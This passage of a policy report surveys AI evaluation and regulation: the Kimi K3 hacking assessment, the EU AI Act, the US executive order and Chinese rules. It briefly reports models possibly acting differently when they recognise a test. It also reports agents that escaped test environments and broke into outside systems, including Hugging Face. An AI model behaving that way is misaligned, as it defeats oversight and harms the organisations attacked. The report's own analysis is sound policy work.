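The Network's *Best Practice* is voluntary guidance for third-party evaluators, meaning companies and research groups that test models they did not build. It recommends that evaluators always score models the same way, but they can vary the prompts. If the aim is to measure the most each model can do, using one prompt for all of them may be unfair to a model that responds better to another. Evaluators should also keep full logs, try a small run before a large one, and check that the company hosting the model is not running a degraded version.

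All of this makes test results easier to compare, but the guidance covers only automated tests that use existing questions. It excludes attempts to break safeguards, tests of agents, assessments by subject experts, and uplift studies, which judgements about misuse rely on heavily. An evaluator could follow the guidance fully and still not know whether a criminal could get around the model's refusals, or whether its answers would be more useful than a search engine. The guidance refers readers to other publications on agents and uplift, and UK AISI expects the Network to work on agents next.

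Even within its chosen subject, the Network has not decided whether a cheaper version of a test counts as good practice, or what an evaluator with little money should do first. France's institute suggests starting from the decision a test is meant to inform and asking which results would change that decision. Light tests can then show whether an expensive one is worthwhile.

The guidance also does not commit any member to accept another's results. Britain and Canada have moved a little closer to doing so. In October 2026 they renewed a partnership that began in May 2024 and agreed to work on compatible standards "to enable recognition and broad uptake" of good security practices, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). They will share findings on advanced models and explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. Sensitive reports can go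 through the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance that also includes the United States, Australia and New Zealand. Six of the Network's ten members are outside that alliance, so Britain and Canada can share material with each other that they cannot share with the whole Network.

### The assessment of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July the British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, published the results of a joint test of its hacking skills in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

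They first used ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks from Carnegie Mellon University. In each task, the model receives a recent flaw in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and must build a working attack. It gets credit for partial progress, such as triggering a crash or reading and changing memory that should be out of reach. Kimi K3 scored 32%, and GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model for hacking in June, scored 24%. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, the ability to run any code on the target, while the most capable models achieved it in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

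The second test was a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", with about 20 machines in four sections. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the most capable US models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Four closed models had done so before, and the best two succeeded in six and seven attempts out of ten.

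The institutes also placed the models on a single scale of hacking skill, where 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model has even odds of solving a task, a model 400 points higher would have odds of 10 to 1 and solve it 91% of the time. Kimi K3's place on the scale is less certain than the others' because it is based on ExploitBench alone.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to build exploits or attack the simulated network. The testers had switched off the safeguards on the American closed models to measure their full ability, but the public versions have them on. The gap between 17 steps and 28.5 therefore reflects a difference in skill. It is a poor guide to which model would help a criminal more, because a weaker model that attempts a task may be more useful than a stronger one that refuses. The comparison was not designed to measure how often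 the American models' safeguards would have refused.

UK AISI and CAISI called the assessment preliminary, and they could run only some of their tests because of how Kimi K3 was hosted. The model started with access to a simulated network that had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and an attack path built in for it to find. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, poorly defended company systems by itself if someone directs it and gets it inside. A hospital with staff monitoring its network would be a harder target than the simulation, though many small clinics have no one doing this.

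### When a developer or its government says no

In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations without first giving it to UK AISI. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the first time the institute had been left out of testing an Anthropic model before release. Later that month it emerged that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. According to Stan, an official told Politico that Washington wanted to secure American systems before partners saw the models.

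The US administration had reversed its request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models after work with developers and the US government.

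The interruption lasted about six weeks, much longer than the eleven days between Kimi K3's release and the planned publication of its weights. It followed only a request, and it affected a close US ally with one of the best-funded institutes in the world, while Kenya or Singapore would have had less bargaining power.

Supporters of voluntary testing can answer that access was restored without a law, and that cooperation gives testers help that is hard to compel, such as a developer's engineers switching safeguards off. That defence depends on developers wanting to cooperate. On 30 November the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks, possibly from inside their laboratories. Such access would not settle what testers may publish. Byrne, a committee member who published the exchange in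 *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), had complained that Anthropic recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about its use of AI to keep AI safe.

### What a good score can hide

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about why newer models behaved better in one evaluation. The improvement could reflect better training or awareness of being tested. That evaluation concerned what models do on their own initiative, but misuse tests have the same weakness. A model that suspects a test may hold back, causing testers to underestimate its skill, or refuse more often than usual, causing them to overestimate its safeguards.

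Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise that they are being tested more often than the company believes. Testers can make tasks more realistic and read the model's reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, but the Network accepts that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

This objection applies much less to a model's successes than to its failures. Kimi K3 completed an attack on the simulated network, regardless of how it interpreted the situation. Its failure to run code on any of the 41 browser tasks is weaker evidence, because it might have succeeded with better elicitation. Institutes can therefore be more confident in announcing that a model is dangerous than in announcing that it isn't.

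Testers also can't infer much about a model's ability to help make biological weapons from its hacking results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 assesses the two separately. The model's hacking performance was the strongest the company had found so far. In biology and chemistry, the company judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new one.

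Terrorism is even further from what the joint tests measure. A bomber needs materials, money and often accomplices, so a useful test would measure whether a model makes any of these easier to get. Institutes can run separate tests for biology and for attack planning and share the results in confidence, as Britain and Canada's arrangement would allow. But the Network's members have agreed least on how to measure the deadliest harms, because their common guidance leaves out uplift studies.

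### Testing models from outside the Network

China is not a member of the Network, although its developers make the best open-weight models. The Kimi K3 assessment partly addresses this gap, because two institutes tested a Chinese model without China's participation. Anyone can do the same with a model whose weights are public. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) reports that UK AISI also keeps Britain in touch with both the United States and China. Scientists from governments outside the Network attended the Network's launch in San Francisco, and Chinese testers can use the published methods without joining it.

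If China became a member, some of the benefits would come sooner. UK AISI and CAISI published their results a week after Moonshot released the model and four days before it planned to publish the weights. Their warning could help companies check their networks, but the institutes could not make Moonshot improve its safeguards or delay publishing the weights. But with China as a member, others might share less about dangerous capabilities, and one of CAISI's stated reasons for taking part is to counter authoritarian influence.

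Chinese testers could act earlier even if China did not join. If a Chinese institute had run the same tests before 16 July, it could have told Moonshot that the safeguards let Kimi K3 attack a company network, and Moonshot would still have had time to change them.

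## What the European Union requires of AI developers

The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, can order a developer to strengthen a model's safeguards or take the model off the EU market. Most national AI institutes don't have these powers. They come from the AI Act, which has been taking effect in stages since August 2024. The Act covers any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based.

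### Which models carry systemic risk

A model counts as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations (FLOP), according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. Its developer must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, but these requirements do little to stop misuse.

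The duties relevant to misuse apply only to models with systemic risk. The Act defines systemic risk as risk that is specific to the most capable models and could spread at scale and harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) repeats this definition. The Act presumes that a model is among the most capable if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the first threshold.

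Suppose a developer plans to train a model with 500 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on 10 trillion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, or 3 × 10^25 FLOP in total. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold, which can be long before training ends. With 100 billion parameters and the same data, the total would be 6 × 10^24 FLOP, and the developer would not have to notify the Commission.

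The developer can argue that its model is a harmless exception, but the Commission can disagree. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. In deciding, the Commission considers test results, how autonomously the model works and how many people use it. This power matters because computing is only a rough guide to danger, and a small model can learn a lot from a large one's answers with little computing. The Commission probably can't designate a specialised model that designs proteins and doesn't handle language, however useful it might be to someone making a pathogen, because such a model isn't general-purpose.

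### From the four duties to a release decision

Article 55 of the Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to test them, including by attacking their safeguards, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. Developers must also report serious incidents and protect the models and the computers they run on against theft and intrusion. Preventing theft also defends against misuse, because a thief who copies a closed model's weights can use the model without the developer's filters and account checks.

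The Act doesn't specify how much testing or protection is enough. Most of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting the same duties.

The Code's Safety and Security chapter names four risks that every signatory must examine. One is loss of control, and the other three are mainly about malicious use:

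- CBRN: the model makes it much easier to carry out a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack, or makes such an attack much more damaging.
- Cyber offence: the model does the same for large, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example by finding flaws and writing exploits automatically.
- Harmful manipulation: the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who take high-stakes decisions.

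None of these systemic risks covers using a cloned voice to trick one pensioner out of her savings. Developers must also look for other systemic risks, which might include a gang making a million such calls, but the chapter is mostly about disasters.

For each risk, the developer writes a threat model and tests the model for the harm, eliciting its abilities as fully as a realistic attacker could. The developer also divides the risk into tiers, usually by what the model can do, and must include at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. A tier for cyber offence might be "takes over a small company's network without expert help". A model that did this in six out of ten attempts on a simulated network would have reached that tier.

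The developer must then decide whether the risk is acceptable with safeguards in place. It can train the model to refuse, filter requests and answers, or release the model to vetted users first. The safeguards must hold up when people try to get around them, and the developer must leave a safety margin in case its tests missed something. If the risk is still unacceptable, the developer can't release the model as planned.

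The Code does not define "adequate" any more precisely than this. It sets no maximum success rate for hacking tests and no limit on uplift in biology. Each company sets its own tiers and margins, so two companies with identical models could follow the Code and reach opposite decisions. Manipulation is the hardest risk to divide into tiers, because laboratory results on persuasion are a poor guide to what would happen in an election.

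The developer must normally send the AI Office a model report by release, setting out the tests, the safeguards and the reasons for releasing the model. The Code also requires tests by qualified independent evaluators, and the developer must attach any reports they produce. The developer can skip outside testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer searched early and found no qualified evaluators.

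After release, the developer must monitor for misuse and report serious incidents. It has two days to report if the model may have contributed to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm to people, property or the environment. Misuse reports will often be incomplete when they are due. A hospital, for example, may know within hours that it has been attacked but take weeks to find out which model the attacker used, or never find out.

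*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the Code's signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter in 2025. The first list of signatories included no Chinese developer. Meta declined to sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, but it is still bound by Article 55. Christoph notes that companies that don't sign can expect more requests for information and will have to answer them in more detail.

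### Open-weight models

The Act exempts most free and open-source models from some documentation requirements, but not those with systemic risk. A developer that publishes the weights of a model above the threshold has the same four duties as one that keeps them private. The Commission counts putting a model on a public download site as offering it in the EU, so these duties also apply to Chinese developers that release models this way.

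The duties are much harder to meet when a developer releases a model's weights openly, because it has no accounts to monitor or close. The Code requires safeguards to suit the way the model is released and to withstand attempts to retrain it. The developer would therefore have to show either that the model falls below the dangerous tiers or that its refusals survive retraining, and few models' refusals do.

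Someone who removes a model's refusals will rarely take on the EU's duties for AI developers. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a person who modifies a model takes on those duties only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold would be about 10^25 FLOP, and removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. Criminal law still applies if they use the model to commit a crime.

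Open releases also weaken one of the Code's requirements for closed models. Signatories are exempt from the commitment to protect a model's weights if a more capable model is openly downloadable. The exemption makes sense because a thief would gain little, but it lets a developer outside the EU lower the protection that signatories owe. If the Commission orders a recall of an open model, the developer can remove the files from its own page, but copies already downloaded will keep working.

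### What the AI Office can demand and what it has done

The duties for new general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the AI Office could enforce them from 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

According to Christoph, the AI Office's powers escalate, starting with demands for documents. If the documents are insufficient, or if the Scientific Panel raises an alert, the Office can evaluate the model or appoint experts to do so. Evaluators can access the model through the developer's service or examine its source code. If the Office finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can require better safeguards and, in the extreme case, restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding, as it does in competition cases.

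The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies to any company with turnover above €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent, the maximum would be more than €9 billion. The same maximum applies to a developer that withholds information or refuses access, so hiding a bad test result doesn't lower the maximum fine.

On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions about Article 55 for developers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

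The AI Office has also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about two incidents from the summer. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model got into the systems of three outside organisations. The companies volunteered documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) quotes a Commission spokesman who called the Act "fully enforced" and pointed out that the Commission can recall models. The publicly known steps so far are requests for information, a much milder measure than a recall.

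Nobody asked the agents to attack those organisations, so the incidents were malfunctions rather than misuse, but they expose a gap that also affects misuse. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers a model that breaks out of a test environment. The Act excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, yet Article 55 requires developers to deal with systemic risks that arise from development. If the exclusion prevails, the AI Office may have little power over a dangerous model that a company uses only internally, even if a spy or a dishonest employee could steal it.

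### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 that mostly gives companies more time. It postpones the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as AI that screens job applicants or helps run a power grid. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products.

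It does not change the duties for general-purpose models, the powers to enforce them or the fines. But it removes the Commission's option of approving the Code by a formal legal act, and confirms that following the Code creates no legal presumption that a company complies with the law.

The AI Office also gained more authority over finished products. It now supervises most AI systems that run on a model from the same corporate group, as well as AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. It can enter the companies' premises in the EU to investigate these systems, copy records and question staff. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until a company complies. An inspector investigating a chatbot may therefore learn details about its underlying model that a written request would have missed.

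### The ban on nudification apps and AI-made abuse material

The Omnibus also added two prohibitions to the Act, and both have applied since 2 December 2026. Lawmakers agreed on them after a worldwide outcry over sexualised pictures that Grok had made of people without their consent, according to Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026).

The first covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of "an identifiable natural person’s intimate parts", or of such a person "engaged in sexually explicit activities", unless the person has given "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". It doesn't cover cartoons or edits that don't expose more of the body or change the sexual act shown. The second covers systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material, which EU law already defines,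 regardless of consent. National law can still permit certain uses, such as police work or testing a system's safeguards.

A provider, the company that puts the system on the market, breaks the ban if the system is meant to make such material. It also breaks the ban if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without much technical modification and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. A deployer, someone who uses the system professionally, breaks the ban only by using the system to make such material.

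| Case | Who breaks the ban |
|---|---|
| A company sells an app for undressing people in photos | The company |
| A general chatbot makes such pictures on a plain request and has no working filter | The chatbot's provider |
| A user gets past strong filters with an elaborate trick, and the provider then closes the gap | Probably not the provider |
| An app maker retrains an open image model on pornography and sells the result for making fake nudes | The app maker, and probably not the original developer |
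| An advertising agency makes ordinary pictures with a poorly filtered chatbot | The provider, but not the agency |

The Omnibus is more specific about what counts as "adequate" safeguards here than the Code is for weapons or hacking. Safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely, even when users try foreseeable ways around them. Its preamble's examples include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering, and detecting abuse. Providers must also act on reports of misuse. An inspector can check much of this by requesting a picture and seeing what the system produces.

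A teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate isn't a deployer, because the Act excludes purely personal use. Police would have to rely on criminal law, which varies between member states. The Omnibus leaves those laws in place.

Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two, so an app maker with a turnover of €1 million could be fined at most €70,000. Authorities can also take the app off the market, which would probably hurt the company more than the fine.

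The AI Office enforces the ban against products like Grok, where one group makes both the model and the chatbot or a large platform includes it. National authorities handle most small apps, and many of those authorities were slow to prepare. Only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission their contact point by March 2026, although the deadline was August 2025, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). An app run anonymously from outside the EU will be even harder to fine, though authorities can press app stores and payment companies to drop it.

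### The Action Plan of July 2026

On 7 July 2026 the Commission published its plan for dealing with AI-assisted hacking. The plan creates no new duties for developers. In it, the Commission acknowledges that the most advanced models and most of the leading external evaluators are based outside the EU.

The Commission will fund an EU evaluation capacity, due in 2027. It must be able to test models' hacking skills and may cover other areas, such as biology. It is meant to check what models can do and whether their safeguards work, and to warn the EU early of new risks. Developers could hire it for the independent tests that the Code requires, and the AI Office could use its results. It won't certify models, so a good result wouldn't prove that a developer had complied with the Act. The Commission will also propose criteria for who counts as a qualified evaluator.

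A separate testing platform, planned for the end of 2026, will let hospitals, power companies and public authorities try out AI on simulated copies of their networks to see whether it helps them find and repair flaws. The EU's cybersecurity agency (ENISA) and the Commission's research centre will run it. The plan also includes a blueprint for giving European defenders early access to restricted models.

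Much of the rest of the plan is about fixing software flaws. The European Commission cites an estimate that 98% of codebases contain open-source components, and that about 80% of those in critical infrastructure have a high-risk or critical flaw. ENISA is to match important open-source projects with sponsors that can lend them staff or AI tools, starting with a pilot in 2026. The Commission will also run a competition to develop AI that helps security teams fix flaws, because AI's ability to find flaws is improving faster than its ability to fix them.

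These measures depend much less on other countries than the duties on developers do, because repairing shared software is close to a best-shot good. Their timing is weaker, since the evaluation capacity will arrive at least five months after the AI Office gained its powers, and the law requiring manufacturers to build security into digital products applies in full only from 11 December 2027.

### The missing technical standards

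Under the Act, if a company follows an official European standard, authorities presume that it complies with the duties the standard covers. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to write such standards for high-risk systems by April 2025. They missed the deadline, and the European Union gives the delay as one of its reasons for postponing the rules for those systems.

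Those standards would not have answered the main questions about misuse anyway, because they cover matters such as data quality, human oversight and protection against tampering. A company could use them to show that its recruitment software resists manipulation, but not that its frontier model gives a novice too little help to make a pathogen. Until there is a European standard for systemic-risk models, the Code is the main shared reference, but it lacks the legal benefit of a standard.

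### Whether the rules are strong enough

Critics object that the rules are vague. According to AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026), the Commission argues that the Act is powerful enough because companies must assess and reduce risks or face huge fines and even bans. Supporters can add that precise limits would quickly go out of date. For example, a hacking test that no model could pass when lawmakers adopted the Act in 2024 might be useless as a limit now. This is a good reason to keep numerical limits out of the law, but a weaker reason to let each company set its own. The AI Office may also struggle to defend a fine in court if nobody has established what the company should have done.

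A related complaint is that the developer tests its own model and decides whether the result is acceptable. The developer knows the model best, though, and the Code adds outside evaluators. The AI Office can also run its own evaluation when it distrusts the developer's answers, and the Commission has opened a secure channel for whistleblowers, according to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). But these checks help only if someone uses them. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post, as 高 reports.

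Staffing is the most concrete problem. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates advanced models had 36 people when its powers began. It has more than 30 companies to question, or about one person per company. Christoph cites the think tank Pour Demain, which recommends having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Omnibus promises the AI Office "adequate resources" without giving a number. The Scientific Panel and hired experts can help, but they can't replace staff who follow a case for months.

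The AI Office could still become an effective regulator after a slow start. After the EU's rules for large online platforms took effect in August 2023, the Commission opened proceedings against X within months but imposed no fine in the first year. Christoph argues that platforms still took the rules more seriously once they saw the Commission asking questions and publishing findings. However, the Commission team enforcing those rules was larger than the AI Office's and had experience from years of competition cases.

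The last worry is that strict rules will make developers launch later in Europe or not at all, leaving its defenders with weaker tools than its attackers. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its models from the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation, although its main dispute was over data protection law. But the AI Act doesn't explain the most important recent restrictions. Britain isn't covered by the Act, and its institute still had to wait for Mythos 5.1 after a request from the US government. Weakening the Act's Article 55 would not have changed that decision.

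## How rules in the United States, China and other countries differ from the EU's

The US government invites developers to submit their strongest models for a secret hacking test, but participation is voluntary. China requires companies to assess many AI services, mostly for illegal or politically forbidden content, before the public can use them. A developer that satisfies the European AI Office may therefore have done little of what the US or Chinese government wants.

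### Executive Order 14409

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to set up a review of new models in four steps:

1. The government develops a classified benchmark of hacking skill. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides which models are skilled enough to count as "covered frontier models".
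2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on is covered.
3. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to improve the security of critical infrastructure.

Suppose a developer plans to give a model to some power companies on 1 March and to the public on 1 April. The government's 30 days would begin on 30 January, because they run before the release to partners, not the public release, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). If the NSA found a problem in February, the developer could still fix it before releasing the model to anyone outside the government.

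The whole process is voluntary for the developer, and the order rules out using the review as a basis for compulsory licences or permits. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. The review also measures only hacking skill, so it would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a pathogen.

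The US government has other ways to apply pressure. The Congressional Research Service notes that the government had already made Anthropic suspend access to a model with advanced hacking skills. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* points to federal contracts, research funding and export controls, which could leave a large developer with little commercial choice.

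The order also created a Treasury-led clearinghouse for software flaws. If five companies use AI models to scan the same free software library, its volunteer maintainers may receive five reports of one flaw and several reports of flaws that don't exist. The clearinghouse is supposed to divide up the scanning, confirm which flaws are real, decide which to fix first and help distribute the repairs. The White House (2026) launched it in July as Gold Eagle and announced that it was already receiving reports of flaws.

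Companies have reason to hesitate before reporting because, according to Latham & Watkins, the order doesn't shield their reports from public records requests or from use in enforcement against them. A central list of unrepaired flaws would also attract spies. The order doesn't provide for sharing the list with other countries, although hospitals in Lisbon or Nairobi that use the same software as American ones would benefit from any repairs.

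### The unpublished framework

According to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026), the White House finished the review framework by its 1 August deadline but would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

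Some companies knew more about the framework than the public did. Campus Technology cites a Politico report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had read a draft and sent joint comments. They wanted to keep running A/B tests, which compare two versions of a model, without government interference, and the White House agreed. The framework reportedly excludes open models. Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the developers of these models were also largely left out of the preview.

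Attackers could learn from the test tasks, so there is good reason to keep those secret, but less reason to keep everything else secret. The government could publish what kind of ability makes a model covered, such as taking over a small company's network without help, while withholding the tasks it uses to check. Five Democratic senators asked for something similar on 3 August. They requested a public framework and an unclassified reply to their questions, with a classified annex if necessary. They also warned that unpredictable restrictions could drive customers to Chinese models.

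The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes having the assessments checked by research centres that already do secret work for the Defense Department and don't depend on AI developers for money. It also recommends that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, because a water company that is turned down currently can't find out why.

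In September the White House added a voluntary accord with six companies on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that no date has been set for the auditors to finish.

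### NIST's guidance on misuse

The most detailed US government guidance on misuse is a draft. In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) published the second version of NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). It is voluntary and covers weapons, hacking, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent, a much wider range than the executive order covers.

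The guidance has seven objectives: identify the risks, plan for them, protect the model from theft, measure the risks, reduce them before release, monitor for misuse afterwards, and disclose what the developer did. The developer starts identifying risks before training. It looks at how people have misused similar models, writes threat models for the new one, and estimates how much risk the new model adds beyond that of existing tools.

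Much of the advice is about making sure tests don't underestimate attackers. Testers who try to break the safeguards should know at least as much about the model as an attacker would. If they have less time or money than real attackers, the developer can compensate by giving them better access or splitting a hard task into parts. If a model's safety depends on keeping its weights secret, developers should not build it until the risk of theft is low enough.

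NIST wrote its draft guidelines on managing misuse risk partly to carry out an executive order by President Joe Biden, which Trump revoked on 20 January 2025. The public consultation closed on 15 March 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, which lists no final version. NIST has continued its work on testing. In May 2026 it announced agreements that let its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

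### California and New York

Binding American rules on frontier models come from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since 1 January 2026 to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold. According to Latham & Watkins, New York and Illinois chose the same figure. The earlier example of a 500-billion-parameter model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP would be classed as having systemic risk in the EU but would not be a frontier model in California. Its developer would have to train it on about 33 trillion tokens instead of 10 trillion to cross the state threshold.

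California places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. With each new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and describe how much outside evaluators were involved. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

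This law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The causes can include a model giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The definition may therefore not cover an attack on a hospital in which a gang directs the model at each stage, however much damage the attack does.

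New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar publication duties but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Congress could override both laws. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) describes a bipartisan draft that would create federal rules for AI and temporarily override certain state laws.

### China's rules on services and its advice on models

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in China. If a company finds someone using its service for illegal activity, it must warn, restrict or cut off the user, keep records and report it to the authorities. Separate rules on synthetic media require providers to verify users' real identities, for example through a phone number. This makes it harder for a banned user to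 open another account than in countries where an email address is enough.

In China, an AI service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before launch. A 2024 technical document, which later became the basis for a national standard, explains how to test these services. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. Assessors put at least 1,000 of them to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse and answer at least 95% of a set of legitimate ones, so a company can't pass with a model that refuses everything.

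These limits are far more precise than anything in the EU's Code, but they measure something else. The 31 risks include terrorism, obscenity, subversion of state power, discrimination and breaches of commercial secrecy. The document also warns companies that people might use models to write malware or make biological and chemical weapons, but it sets no pass mark for either.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework gives more attention to those dangers. Version 2.0, which the national cybersecurity standards committee published in September 2025, warns that terrorists could use AI to learn how to build nuclear, biological, chemical or missile weapons, and that AI makes cyberattacks easier. It also warns that flaws in an open base model spread to the products built on it, and that open models make it easier for criminals to train malicious models of their own. But the framework is advisory,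 and it does not tell developers to withhold the weights of models above some level of capability.

China's binding rules also leave the release of open model weights largely unregulated. They cover companies that provide a service, including through a programming interface, and exempt research and development that is not offered to the public in China. A company that runs a chatbot in Shanghai must have it assessed, but the Interim Measures contain no separate test for publishing the same model's weights. The government also promotes open-source AI as industrial policy. When Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights, its public service had to meet the content rules, but it was the British and American institutes that published a warning about the model's hacking capabilities.

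### Britain, South Korea and Japan

In Britain, as elsewhere, testers who get an AI model to produce child sexual abuse material commit a crime, even if they are only checking whether it can. In November 2025 the government proposed letting ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection charities to run such tests.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, sets safety requirements for models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but the maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000). Japan's 2025 AI law has no fines. The Japanese government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and advise the companies involved, but it relies on their wish to stay on good terms with it to get them to follow its advice.

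### The regimes side by side

| | EU | US executive order | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which models | General-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 FLOP | Models above a classified hacking threshold, reportedly only closed ones | Models above 10^26 FLOP, with most duties for large developers | Services offered to the public in China |
| Which harms | CBRN, cyber offence, manipulation, loss of control | Hacking | Catastrophes with over 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | Illegal content and use, including political content |
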